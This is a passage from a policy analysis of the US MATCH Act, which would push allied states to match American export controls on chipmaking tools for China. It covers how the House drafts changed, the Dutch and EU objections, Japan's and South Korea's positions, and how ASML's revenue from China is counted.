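American toolmakers could also supply China from factories abroad. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* described an etching chamber that Lam could not ship to China from the United States but could legally sell from Malaysia to an advanced Chinese fab, as long as no Americans were involved. The foreign direct product rules of December 2024 were partly a response to such sales.

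Chinese toolmakers have made uneven progress. According to the committee, they supplied 14% of their home market in 2023, up from 6% in 2020. ChinaTalk judges their etching and deposition tools good enough, or nearly so, for advanced chips, though the companies could not quickly build enough to replace Tokyo Electron's. Lithography is far behind. The committee cites reports that SMIC was testing a Chinese DUV prototype in 2025, and Epoch AI does not expect China to produce advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

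China can also spread its existing chipmaking knowledge among its own companies. STEEL Team and colleagues report that the government has directed SMIC to license its two newest processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese chipmaker. Controls that name only SMIC become less effective once a second company can make the same chips.

Nobody can sensibly give each of the four causes a percentage, because one AI chip may depend on all of them. SMIC might print it on a Dutch machine, etch it with an American tool bought under licence, polish it with a Chinese one and pair it with Korean memory from a stockpile. The sales data also do not link specific machines to the chips they made, so they cannot show how much AI computing power China would have lost if allied rules had matched American ones. The committee itself credits the existing American, Dutch and Japanese controls with helping to limit China's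 advanced chip production. Its prediction that production would "grind to a halt" without foreign tools is harder to accept, since the machines already in China would keep working for some time.

### Do controls speed up Chinese rivals?

ASML argues that restrictions encourage China to develop competing machines sooner. A Chinese fab would normally prefer a proven foreign tool to an unreliable domestic one. If it can't buy the foreign tool, or fears losing access to it later, it has a reason to buy the domestic one and help its manufacturer fix the faults. The manufacturer gains revenue and experience it would otherwise have struggled to get.

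CNAS replies that selling tools to China also helps Chinese toolmakers, because engineers there learn from the foreign machines they operate and service. The House Select Committee on the CCP adds that China was trying to replace foreign tools long before the controls. A 2015 Chinese government roadmap called for domestic immersion machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. The committee thinks partial controls are the worst choice, because they let Chinese toolmakers replace foreign tools one at a time while their customers keep using imported ones. Under a complete ban, China would have to replace all the foreign tools at once. DIIS's *Export controls effectively constrain China's advance in microchip production* considers it very unlikely that any country could make all the equipment it needs for efficient mass production.

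The evidence is consistent with both arguments. Chinese toolmakers gained market share as controls tightened, which fits ASML's argument, but they were also receiving very large subsidies. They made the least progress in lithography, where the ban on EUV has been strictest, but lithography is also the hardest technology to copy.

How much the gaps matter probably depends on the tool. If Tokyo Electron stopped selling etchers to China, fabs could turn to Chinese models that are already nearly good enough, and their orders would help those models improve. But fabs would have no comparable Chinese machine to buy if ASML stopped selling and servicing immersion machines. They would have a stronger reason to develop one, but that could take years.

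## What would the MATCH Act make allies do?

The MATCH Act would require the US government to ask allied supplier states to adopt American-style controls on chipmaking tools, and to regulate those states' companies directly if the states missed a deadline. The first version set the deadline at 150 days after the bill became law, and later House drafts extended it to 240. As of December 9, 2026, the bill was part of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which still needed final votes in both chambers.

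Congress cannot give orders to allied governments, so every duty in the bill falls on American officials, mainly the head of BIS and the secretary of state. They must coordinate with the departments of Defense and Energy. They can already do much of what the bill describes, including ending the Dutch exemption from the chip-tool rules, but the bill would remove most of their freedom to decide whether and when to act.

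### From diplomacy to American control

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the first version on April 2, 2026, with ten co-sponsors from both parties. Its text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), sets out a procedure that starts on the day the bill becomes law:

1. Officials start negotiating at once. They ask each allied supplier state to put country-wide controls on a list of tools. They also ask it to refuse licences for selling almost anything to a list of Chinese plants, or for servicing equipment there.
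2. By day 60, they complete the two lists, which they then update every year.
3. By day 90, they tell Congress which countries have not agreed and what incentives might persuade them.
4. By day 150, they either certify that every allied supplier state has the required controls in force, or name the ones that do not. By the same day, they must extend American controls to every American-made tool on the list.
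5. They may postpone the deadline once, by up to 90 days. To do so, they must certify that the delay serves national security and that at least one ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards matching controls. They must also explain how they are preventing China from stockpiling tools in the meantime.
6. If they cannot certify that every ally has complied, they must impose American controls on tools and components from the countries they named. They must also prohibit sales from those countries to the listed plants and refuse licences for servicing there.
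7. Once an ally has adopted all the required controls, they may lift the American ones for goods exported from that country.
8. If they find that the ally has since weakened, suspended or revoked its controls, they must restore the American ones within 60 days.
9. The law expires after five years.

This timetable looks tight compared with 2023, when Japan and the Netherlands would both have missed a 150-day deadline. After they reached an understanding with Washington on January 27, Japan's new rules took 177 days to come into force and the Dutch rules took 217. Both countries would have met the deadline with the full extension, but they had a head start because talks had begun before the January meeting.

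Officials "may" lift American controls when an ally complies, but they "shall" restore them if it later stops complying. An ally that missed the deadline and then did everything Washington asked would have no guarantee that the controls would be lifted.

One ally's refusal could also lead to restrictions on the others. Officials can certify success only if all allied supplier states have complied. If they can't certify it, the sales restrictions apply only to exports from the countries they named, but the servicing clause has no such limit. As worded, it could oblige Washington to respond to a Dutch refusal by restricting Japanese engineers' work in Chinese fabs too, even if Japan had adopted every control. Officials could then lift the controls for Japan, but the bill would not require them to.

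Expiry would end the duty to impose controls, but BIS could probably keep the regulations in force under its existing powers. Companies would also remain bound by legal obligations they had already incurred.

### How far the definitions reach

The broadest term in the bill is "applicable item". It means anything that BIS regulates or could regulate, including:

- a foreign product with more than zero per cent controlled American content
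- a foreign product that contains a chip, if American technology, software or equipment presumably helped to design or make the chip

BIS already applies this presumption about chips, but only as guidance that it can withdraw. The bill would put it into law.

Officials would list a tool if neither China nor any other "country of concern" makes a comparable product in high volume. This test is meant to avoid banning sales that Chinese toolmakers could easily replace. But the April bill also sets a minimum list, which includes every immersion DUV machine "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". Older immersion machines have faced looser controls because they align patterns less precisely, and the bill would end that. The minimum list also includes tools for making the vertical connections in high-bandwidth memory.

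The MATCH Act also defines "allied supplier country" broadly, as any country other than a country of concern that makes a listed tool or component, whether or not it is a formal ally. Germany would qualify if officials listed Zeiss's optics. South Korea, Singapore and Malaysia could qualify too, although none is on BIS's current list of exempt countries. Each additional country makes it less likely that officials could certify full compliance by day 150.

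The list of restricted plants starts with Chinese-owned fabs that make advanced chips. The April bill adds plants linked to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, or any Chinese toolmaker, whatever those plants make. It also adds the plants of companies that have a joint venture, research agreement or technology-transfer arrangement with one of these firms, without requiring those plants to be in China. Read literally, this clause could have put a European chipmaker's fabs in Europe on the list because the company had developed a product with Hua Hong. Baumgartner and his co-sponsors almost certainly didn't intend that, and he removed the clause from his next draft.

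The bill would exempt from its restrictions sales to foreign-owned fabs in China that already exist when it becomes law, such as Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an and TSMC's fab in Nanjing. A fab would keep the exemption only as long as a company from outside the countries of concern owned and operated it. The text does not address what happens when an exempt fab expands.

### What the Netherlands would have to change

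Dutch companies already need a licence to ship an immersion machine to any buyer in China. To meet the bill's demand for country-wide controls, the Dutch government would mainly have to refuse applications that it now approves. It could keep the country-neutral wording of its regulations, because the bill accepts "other controls and licensing policies having the same practical effect".

The demand for end-user controls would require more new law. The Netherlands now allows sales of dry DUV machines to the listed plants without a licence. It would have to restrict those sales, along with sales of nearly everything else those plants might buy.

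Servicing would be harder still, because Dutch licences do not cover every kind of work engineers do. The bill's definition of servicing includes training, remote diagnosis, troubleshooting and passing on good maintenance practices. In the April version, a country-wide control on a tool also meant refusing licences to service it anywhere in China, except at the exempt foreign-owned plants. ASML would have had to stop maintaining immersion machines in Chinese fabs that make ordinary chips for cars.

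### Why the sponsors want it

In the bill's opening section, the sponsors argue that AI is changing the military balance of power, and that the United States and its allies still have an advantage in the tools for making advanced chips. They say adversaries are exploiting gaps between existing controls, so all the supplier states should apply the same restrictions. This, they add, would also give companies in different countries "a level global playing field". Baumgartner said in December that the aim was to keep the "world's most advanced microchip manufacturing equipment from being sold to China" (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

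The House Select Committee on the CCP collected sales figures that support the sponsors' argument about gaps between allied rules, but the figures also show heavy American sales to companies that Washington was slow to restrict. The bill partly addresses this by requiring BIS to tighten its own controls by the same deadline.

The security and commercial aims can conflict. If an ally refused to cooperate, tighter American rules would still deny China some tools but would also shift sales to foreign competitors. The April bill put security first in that case, because American toolmakers would face the new restrictions whatever the allies did. The next draft gave the companies more protection.

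### How the House drafts changed

Baumgartner replaced the bill's whole text with a new version dated April 20, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 36 to 8. On June 16 he drafted another version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), to add to the House defence bill.

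| | April 2 bill | April 20 substitute | June 16 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review due | Day 60 | Day 90 | Day 90, in consultation with allies |
| Allies' deadline | Day 150 | Day 240 | Day 240 |
| Single extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days | Up to 60 days |
| Applications to sell listed tools | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing | Policy of denial | Licence required | Licence required |
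| Tools that officials must list | All immersion DUV machines, several named etching and deposition tools, and anything that already needs a licence for all of China | Tools and parts already under strict American or allied controls, plus certain entries on the US control list | Only the entries on the US control list |
| Companies whose plants the bill covers whatever they make | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong, Chinese toolmakers, and their affiliates and partners | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, if American controls already restricted them; Chinese toolmakers | Same as April 20 |
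| Confidential certification to Congress | No provision | No provision | Allowed |

The longer deadline was a real concession. If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, the April 2 version would require certification by May 31, or by August 29 with the full extension. The two later drafts would set the ordinary deadline at August 29 and let officials extend it to October 28.

The change to a presumption of denial is modest, because licensing officers would still refuse unless the applicant gave them a good reason not to. Only a few sales might get through. Allies would have to adopt this softer standard themselves. If an ally missed the deadline, all three drafts would still require Washington to prohibit sales from that country to the listed plants. An ally could therefore get somewhat gentler treatment for its companies by writing its own rules.

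The later drafts gave allies much more discretion over servicing. An ally would have to require a licence for work at the listed plants, but the drafts don't say outright that it must refuse the applications. But officials would have to certify in their annual reports that the United States and its allies review servicing applications "under the same standard". This could mean the same standard as one another, or the presumption of denial that applies to sales.

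The later drafts probably still cover every immersion machine. They no longer name these machines, but they refer to the lithography entry on the US control list and require officials to ignore one of its technical limits, apparently the one for overlay. The special etching and deposition tools named in April stay on the list only if they fall under a remaining entry or officials add them during a review.

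The June amendment also changed the test for adding other tools to the list. Officials would compare Chinese products with those that American and allied companies sell, instead of with the world market leader's product. A Chinese etcher that matched an average Western model could help keep that type of tool off the list, even if the best Western model was still better.

Baumgartner's June amendment also corrected what looks like a drafting mistake. Under the two April texts, officials could certify an ally's compliance only if it required licences for "all applicable items", without limiting this requirement to the listed plants. Taken literally, the ally would have had to control nearly every product with a chip in it. The amendment limited the requirement to the listed plants.

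Some of the changes made the bill stricter. The April 20 substitute treats lenient licensing as a form of backsliding, so a government could trigger American controls by approving too many applications, even without changing its regulations. To apply this clause, Washington would need to know how allies decide individual cases, information the Dutch government does not publish. The substitute therefore requires officials to explain, before they lift controls, how they will monitor an ally.

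The substitute also suggests ways for BIS to enforce the law. BIS could end the exemptions that allied countries now have and restrict American components that foreign toolmakers need. For servicing, it could use an existing rule against working on illegally exported equipment. That rule could help BIS reach foreign engineers, whose work on lawfully sold machines is mostly outside American law. When the controls took effect, BIS would have to write to the heads of foreign toolmakers about their new duties and the penalties for breaking them.

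### Who got the bill narrowed?

The three House drafts don't record who asked for each change, but their dates rule out some explanations. Allied governments and parliaments took these steps in public in 2026:

- In June, the Dutch government lobbied against the bill, according to Xinhua.
- On November 18, Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, reported that the Dutch government had told POLITICO it objected to the bill's reach over ASML's sales to China.
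- On November 26, the Tweede Kamer urged Congress not to pass the bill in its current form, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen* (2026).
- On November 30, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers. Several ministers raised the bill with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who had joined by video.
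- On December 3, the Tweede Kamer was writing directly to Congress, which Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026) described as an unusual step for a parliament.
- On December 4, Prime Minister Rob Jetten said that his cabinet would send Congress a letter too, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026).
- On December 9, EenVandaag's *Ministers én premier Rob Jetten naar Amerika om 'ASML-wet' tegen te houden* (2026) described trips to the United States by Jetten and his ministers to try to stop the bill.

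Most of the narrowing appeared in the April 20 draft, 18 days after Baumgartner introduced the bill and before any of these steps. Allied diplomats may have complained privately in that time, but the public campaign came too late to explain the longer deadline or the softer rules on servicing.

Two additions to that draft clearly favour American toolmakers. One forbids the commerce secretary to extend the deadline if doing so would harm American companies' technological lead over allied ones. The other provides that nothing in the bill directs officials to impose unilateral controls that allies do not match in practice. BIS might use the second clause to delay new restrictions on American companies while an ally held out, although another part of the draft requires those restrictions by day 240. Both American toolmakers and sponsors who had promised a level playing field had good reason to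 want these clauses, and the text doesn't show which of them was responsible.

The June amendment has better signs of allied influence. It requires Washington to consult allies when drawing up the lists and lets officials report to Congress confidentially. Confidentiality would suit governments that have never published their understandings with Washington. The Dutch were lobbying that month. But Baumgartner could have added these provisions on his own initiative to make cooperation easier.

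### Into the defence bill

Supporters attached the MATCH Act to the NDAA because Congress passes a defence bill every year. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that by mid-July there was a move to include it along with two other measures on exports to China: the AI Overwatch Act, which concerns sales of advanced AI chips, and the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop smuggling.

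The House passed its own defence bill on July 22 by only 216 to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). That vote is weak evidence of House support for chip-tool controls, because the House had also attached a divisive provision on voter eligibility (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). The 36 to 8 committee vote is better evidence.

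Senators had also introduced the MATCH Act on April 2. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to include all three export measures. House and Senate leaders had already accepted them, and Scott's was the only approval still needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

Even so, on the morning of December 8, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) suggested that the bill might be delayed until the following year. Later that day, Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, released the negotiated text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which runs to more than 4,000 pages and includes the MATCH Act.

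Chris McGuire, the former US official who wants tighter controls, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the December version was softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can now buy. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, adds that the text presses allies to stop servicing tools in Chinese fabs. Neither account gives the December deadlines, the length of any extension or the full list of tools, which may differ from those in the June amendment. McGuire's comparison with the original doesn't show that the autumn lobbying worked, because Baumgartner had already softened the bill considerably by April 20.

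On December 9, the text was due to go to the House Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate, and then to both chambers for final votes. If they pass it, the president still has to sign it.

The administration would then have to carry out the law. Sebastian Reyn, ASML's head of geopolitical affairs, told Dutch members of parliament that this was not certain, according to Nieuws.nl's *ASML en de Match Act* (2026). His doubt is reasonable, because BIS has declined to enforce its own rules before and the Dutch trade minister has said he would ask Washington not to enforce this law. The three House drafts would also apply an existing exemption that shields export-control decisions from most lawsuits over how agencies make rules. This would make it hard for a toolmaker to challenge the new controls in an American court, or for anyone to sue BIS for failing to impose them.

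## Why do allied governments object?

The Dutch government leads the public opposition to the MATCH Act, although it shares the aim of keeping sensitive chip technology out of dangerous hands. On June 23, 2026, trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma was in Washington to complain about the bill to commerce secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress. On the same trip he signed the declaration that brought the Netherlands into Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that coordinate their AI supply chains. Sterling and Alper's *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill* quotes him as calling "cooperation by force" undesirable.

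In written answers to parliament eight days earlier, Sjoerdsma (2026) said that the Netherlands has its own export controls because it shares its partners' concerns about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology. The record supports him, since the Dutch tightened their rules in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and in 2024 they did so knowing that Beijing would object. Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry said it was "dissatisfied". The Dutch dispute with Washington is mainly about who decides on the restrictions, and secondarily about how strict they should be.

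### Who decides what is dangerous?

When officials decide on an export licence, they weigh what a buyer might do with a machine against the drawbacks of refusing the sale, and their judgement reflects what their own country fears. The Dutch argue that each government must make this judgement for itself, because it is part of national security policy. In Washington, Sjoerdsma said the bill might let the United States "take control over some of these decisions". In November, the Dutch foreign ministry told POLITICO that extraterritorial measures are "unacceptable between partners", according to Stanciuc. Prime Minister Rob Jetten and foreign minister Tom Berendsen had already raised the Dutch objections when the king and queen visited the United States that spring.

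The European Commission agrees with the Dutch. After EU trade ministers met on November 30, trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said controls between allies should be "agreed not imposed" (The Star, *EU backs Netherlands in fight over US curbs on ASML's China business*, 2026). Like the Dutch, the EU shares Washington's goal, but it warns against coercing European toolmakers (dpa-AFX, *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster*, 2026).

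A more technical objection comes from European law. Sjoerdsma told parliament that under the EU's dual-use regulation, officials judge every licence application on its merits, and that an export control is not an export ban. The bill asks allies to refuse applications to sell listed tools to China by default. Officials who did this would not be judging each case in the way Sjoerdsma described.

The bill's sponsors respond to the sovereignty objection by noting that their procedure starts with negotiations, and that Washington would restrict an ally's exports only if the ally had not adopted matching controls by the deadline. They also argue that gaps in one country's rules endanger the others. This is a serious point, because a chip made on a Dutch machine could guide a weapon aimed at American forces. The United States therefore has an interest in the machine's sale even if The Hague considers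 it safe.

Washington's interest in an ally's decision doesn't automatically give it the right to make that decision, and a negotiation is only partly voluntary when failing to agree brings a penalty. CSIS also doubts that Washington is equipped to negotiate. It reports that BIS has restricted travel to Wassenaar meetings, cut back its staff's contacts with foreign governments, and lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier agreements. An ally could miss the deadline partly because too few American officials are available to settle the technical details.

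### How dangerous are the older machines?

The Dutch and American governments agree that China should not have the most advanced tools. Sterling and Alper report that they disagree about whether ASML may sell and service some less advanced equipment. Sjoerdsma calls the Dutch approach "surgical". It is meant to stop the spread of weapons and other unwanted uses, so it could still allow companies to supply a fab that makes chips for cars.

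Other Dutch politicians make broader claims. On December 8, 2026, finance minister Eelco Heinen disputed that ASML's exports would give China a technological advantage, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Finance Minister Heinen on MATCH Act* (2026). A few days earlier, parliament had warned Congress in a letter that the bill could undermine the technological lead it is meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). ASML had given a similar warning, which its finance chief, Roger Dassen, repeated in October.

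Heinen's argument doesn't fit well with parliament's, because if ASML's older machines do little for China, it matters less whether China learns to build them. It would be more consistent to argue that the machines do help China, but that buying them keeps Chinese fabs dependent on a supplier that could later stop selling to them.

The American reply is that SMIC already makes its best chips on immersion machines, and that a buyer who promises to make ordinary chips can switch to other chips once the machine is installed. Fedasiuk and Torres would therefore disregard such promises.

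This disagreement depends on whether officials can tell in advance what a fab will make, and can check later. If so, Dutch case-by-case licensing causes less damage than a country-wide ban; otherwise, it gives a false sense of security. Outsiders have little evidence either way because the Dutch don't publish their licensing decisions.

NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) reports that in June Lutnick accused ASML of getting around the restrictions and said that one of its most sophisticated machines had reached China. ASML denied it. Even if Lutnick was right, one diverted machine would be evidence of weak enforcement but would do little to show whether the Dutch should control more kinds of machine.

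Two governments can assess the same memory-chip fab differently. CSIS warns that cutting off tools and servicing for CXMT and YMTC, China's main memory makers, would worsen a worldwide shortage. Memory prices had risen by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, and the European Commission was preparing to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within seven years. A European official could reasonably want CXMT to keep producing. An American official could just as reasonably make CXMT the first target, because Huawei lacks high-bandwidth memory for its AI chips and CXMT is most likely to supply it.

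### Who pays for a joint control?

Allied governments and companies also object that the burden would fall unevenly. Sjoerdsma told parliament that measures as broad as the MATCH Act could cut chip-equipment companies' revenue, weaken their market position and make trade and investment less predictable. Zeiss, the German company that makes ASML's optics, warned of a disproportionate burden on European high-tech firms, according to a POLITICO report relayed by Xinhua.

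The choice of tools gives allied governments some reason to complain. A ban on selling immersion machines to China would cost ASML and Nikon sales but would cost American toolmakers nothing directly. The clause in the later House drafts that protects American companies' technological lead over allied companies is also hard to explain as a security measure.

Some Dutch politicians suspect that this commercial effect is intended. In late 2024, a member of parliament asked the government whether it agreed that export controls are not meant for economic purposes, and how that fitted with American restrictions that were hurting Europe's most important technology company. According to the Tweede Kamer, the government replied that controls exist to strengthen security and prevent unwanted uses, and that each country makes its own analysis, but it didn't accuse Washington of protectionism.

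The sponsors answer that the current rules are the unfair ones, because allied toolmakers could often keep selling to Chinese companies that Washington had already restricted. American companies also still have a lot of business in China to lose. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA earned a combined $19 billion there in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. ASML earned about €10.8 billion there, based on the 33% share given in IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

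Those figures weaken the claim that the bill simply favours American firms, because tighter American rules would hit part of that $19 billion too. But equal rules can still cause very unequal losses when each country makes different tools, and Dutch losses would be concentrated in one company. Sjoerdsma told the news agency ANP that the bill concerned "the core of our economy and our earning capacity", in NL Times' translation. American critics can fairly ask how this fits with his assurance to parliament that national security is decisive in export control.

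### Selling chips while banning machines

Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced AI chips to China. IO+ reports that critics see a contradiction between those sales and a bill that would stop ASML from selling older machines. According to IO+, European Parliament members Bart Groothuis of the Netherlands and Bernd Lange of Germany are among those who argue that selective enforcement could erode European trust. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's analysis of the bill similarly complained that Congress wanted to bind ASML while the administration had spent a year arguing about whether to sell Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips to China.

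Part of the explanation is that Congress and the White House want different things. CSIS describes the MATCH Act as conflicting with White House policy, which in spring 2026 favoured an economic détente with China. The lawmakers behind the bill are mostly trying to limit the administration's freedom to relax controls, and the negotiated defence bill of December 8, 2026 also contains measures on AI chips.

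Chips and machines arguably also deserve different treatment, since a lithography machine outlasts many generations of imported chips. A government could therefore sell China some chips, to keep its companies dependent on American designs, and still refuse it the machines. The Dutch can make the same argument about dependence, since Chinese fabs that rely on ASML's engineers also depend on the West. But a serviced machine adds to China's own production in a way that an imported chip doesn't, so the American distinction is reasonable as long as chip sales stay limited.

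It does less to reassure an ally that has to deal with both branches of government. The administration that licenses Nvidia's sales would also judge whether Dutch licensing was too lenient. It could relax American controls in a trade deal after the Dutch had tightened theirs.

CSIS says that American pressure related to the Affiliates Rule, which BIS issued in September 2025, was one reason the Dutch government took back control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of basic chips. China retaliated, and the disruption reached car factories in Mexico. The United States suspended the rule in November 2025. The Dutch had other reasons for acting against Nexperia, so the suspension doesn't prove that Washington abandoned them. Still, ministers who remember the episode will be less willing to take risks for an American rule that may not last.

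### Does one concession lead to another?

A Dutch minister considering whether to match the American controls would also have to consider what Washington might want next. A month after the first Dutch controls took effect in 2023, BIS claimed authority over the older immersion machines that those controls did not cover. In April 2024, Washington sent a delegation that included Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, as part of an effort to get the Dutch to stop servicing some machines in China (Fortune, 2024). That September, the Dutch took over licensing of the older immersion machines.

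The Dutch expanded their list of controlled chipmaking equipment again from April 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment* presented this as a response to new American rules. A year later came the MATCH Act, which would extend controls to all immersion machines and again sought to restrict servicing. Stan describes the Dutch as having mostly yielded to American pressure before the act. On November 26, 2026, Sjoerdsma told parliament, "We will not simply be told what to do."

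American officials can explain the same sequence as a response to China. Chinese fabs found ways to make better chips on older machines, and bought more of those machines when the Dutch restricted the newer ones. Controls that stayed the same while China adapted would soon become useless. On this account, Washington would have asked for more even if the Dutch had refused its first request, so the history can't show that giving way caused the later demands.

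The text of the bill supports the Dutch objection better than the history does. An ally that met the first set of demands would have to keep up with yearly updates to the lists, and one that complied late would have no guarantee of relief. Tom's Hardware notes that putting controls into law would also make them harder to loosen, because Congress would have to act. The five-year expiry date is the main limit on this. An ally that wanted more certainty could ask for a fixed list, or for a guarantee that compliance ends the American controls, but either would weaken Washington's ability to respond to China's next workaround.

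### How the allies' positions differ

| Government | What it has at stake | Public position by December 9, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML and ASM International | Opposes the bill; would ask Washington not to enforce it |
| Germany | Zeiss and Trumpf, which supply ASML | Backed the Dutch on November 30 |
| France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden | No large maker of the lithography tools in dispute | Backed the Dutch on November 30 |
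| European Commission | A common EU approach to export controls | Has serious concerns; offers closer coordination as an equal |
| Japan | Tokyo Electron, Nikon, Canon and others | No public campaign |
| South Korea | Its own toolmakers, and Samsung's and SK Hynix's fabs in China | No public campaign |

The six European governments have different reasons for standing together. Germany has a direct industrial interest. Portugal and Sweden have much less, so their support suggests that they care about the principle or want to show solidarity with another EU member. The group includes only six of the EU's 27 members, and its tone varies. France's trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, told reporters that France was worried but would wait to see what Congress decided, according to the POLITICO report. Jetten was blunter when he appeared beside President Emmanuel Macron in Paris at the start of December,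 calling the restrictions "extremely unwise", according to The Hague Insider.

The Commission also has an institutional reason to object. It has been trying to bring national export controls closer together, and CSIS argues that American measures against one member state would undercut that work. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) describes Brussels as already preparing for a trade confrontation. Sjoerdsma was more careful in June, when he told parliament that European law offers several ways to soften the effects of foreign extraterritorial rules but declined to say which he might use against this bill.

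Neither Japan nor South Korea appears to have campaigned publicly against the MATCH Act as the Dutch have, but that doesn't mean they support it. In April, Dutch MP Michiel Hoogeveen asked whether his government was discussing the bill with Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and the Commission. According to *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen* (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026), the government replied that it was in constant contact with other countries that have the technology, that these talks included the MATCH Act, and that the details were confidential.

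Japan has as much reason as the Netherlands to object, since the bill would affect both its lithography companies and Tokyo Electron. However, its relations with China are much worse, and have been tense since November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China attacked Taiwan. In June 2026 China put 40 Japanese organisations on its export-control and watch lists (Hsiao, 2026, *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists*). In September it imposed deposits of up to 99.2% on imports of a Japanese chipmaking chemical (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026, *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*).

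Fear of China explains why Tokyo doesn't endorse the bill, but not why Tokyo doesn't oppose it, since open opposition would please Beijing. A more likely reason is that Japan depends on American military protection and might need American help in a war over Taiwan, so it has good cause to avoid a public quarrel about exports to China. Tokyo also handled the 2023 controls quietly, and it would benefit from any concession the Dutch won even if it stayed silent. These are inferences from Japan's position, and Tokyo may have reasons it has not made public.

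South Korea's interests conflict. Samsung and SK Hynix need foreign machines for their fabs in China, and CSIS notes that both have relied on one-year waivers to import DUV equipment. The bill would exempt those fabs, though perhaps not later expansions. It would also restrict CXMT and YMTC, which compete with the two Korean companies in memory chips. But the bill could cover South Korea's own toolmakers too. Seoul could gain or lose depending on how American officials write the lists, which gives it a reason to ask for favourable terms in private before taking a side.

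### Critics inside the Netherlands

Dutch politicians have criticised the bill. Nicole Maes, a member of parliament, called it "disastrous" for ASML and the Dutch economy, while Hoogeveen asked whether a servicing ban would force ASML to break its contracts. Sjoerdsma replied that the bill could stop companies from maintaining machines they had already delivered, but did not say whether this would breach their contracts.

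ASML's sales to China also have critics in the Netherlands. In October 2025, the public broadcaster's current-affairs programme Nieuwsuur (2025) asked the company about five shipments it had made to Chinese customers in 2024. The programme's journalists said their research had linked those customers to China's defence industry. They asked whether ASML knew about the links and whether the products were essential to the customers' machines.

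If the journalists were right, the shipments would weaken the Dutch government's claim that its controls are precise enough to prevent unwanted uses, and would strengthen the American case for refusing more licences. A Dutch critic of those sales could still want the Dutch government to be the one refusing them, and ministers could tighten licensing for customers with military links without accepting any American authority over ASML.

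## What do the tool companies stand to lose?

China is a large market for every major toolmaker, but the MATCH Act would close only part of it, and companies could sell some of the blocked machines elsewhere. *Le géant européen ASML s'oppose au MATCH Act* (Boero, 2026) reported on December 9, 2026, that ASML had publicly opposed the bill and feared knock-on effects across the chip industry. Two months earlier, the company had announced a record quarter, with sales of €11.7 billion and a net profit of €5 billion (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). A company with more orders than it can fill can do without some customers for a while. The greater risk is that those customers may have found another supplier by the time the shortage ends.

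### What the figures for ASML count

Published figures for ASML's exposure to China range from 5% of its revenue to a third. They differ mainly because they count different things.

The most common figure for China's share of ASML's sales in 2025 is 33%. TrendForce treats it as a share of total revenue, but Zacks' *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing* gives it as a share of net system sales, which exclude servicing and upgrades. ASML's *Financial performance* puts machine sales that year at €24.5 billion, so China bought about €8.1 billion of machines. Applying 33% to all of ASML's sales gives €10.8 billion, which is too high.

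The 2024 figures give an estimate of the missing servicing revenue. Stock Analysis' *ASML Holding N.V. (ASML)* lists total Chinese revenue of €10.2 billion for that year. China accounted for 41% of machine sales, or €8.9 billion, which leaves about €1.3 billion for servicing and upgrades. If that amount stayed the same in 2025, or grew by 26% like ASML's overall servicing business, ASML earned between €9.4 billion and €9.7 billion in China. That is 29 to 30% of total sales, which explains why some estimates use 29%.

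ASML (2026) told investors to expect about 20% of its total net sales in 2026 to come from China. Caixin Global (2026) compares this with 33% for 2025, but the two percentages have different bases, so the comparison exaggerates the fall. In euros, sales to China are hardly falling. In the results interview *ASML Holding NV* (2026), ASML's October forecast for the year was €44 billion to €45 billion, and 20% of that is about €8.9 billion. China's share is shrinking mostly because ASML's sales elsewhere are growing so fast.

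| Figure | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
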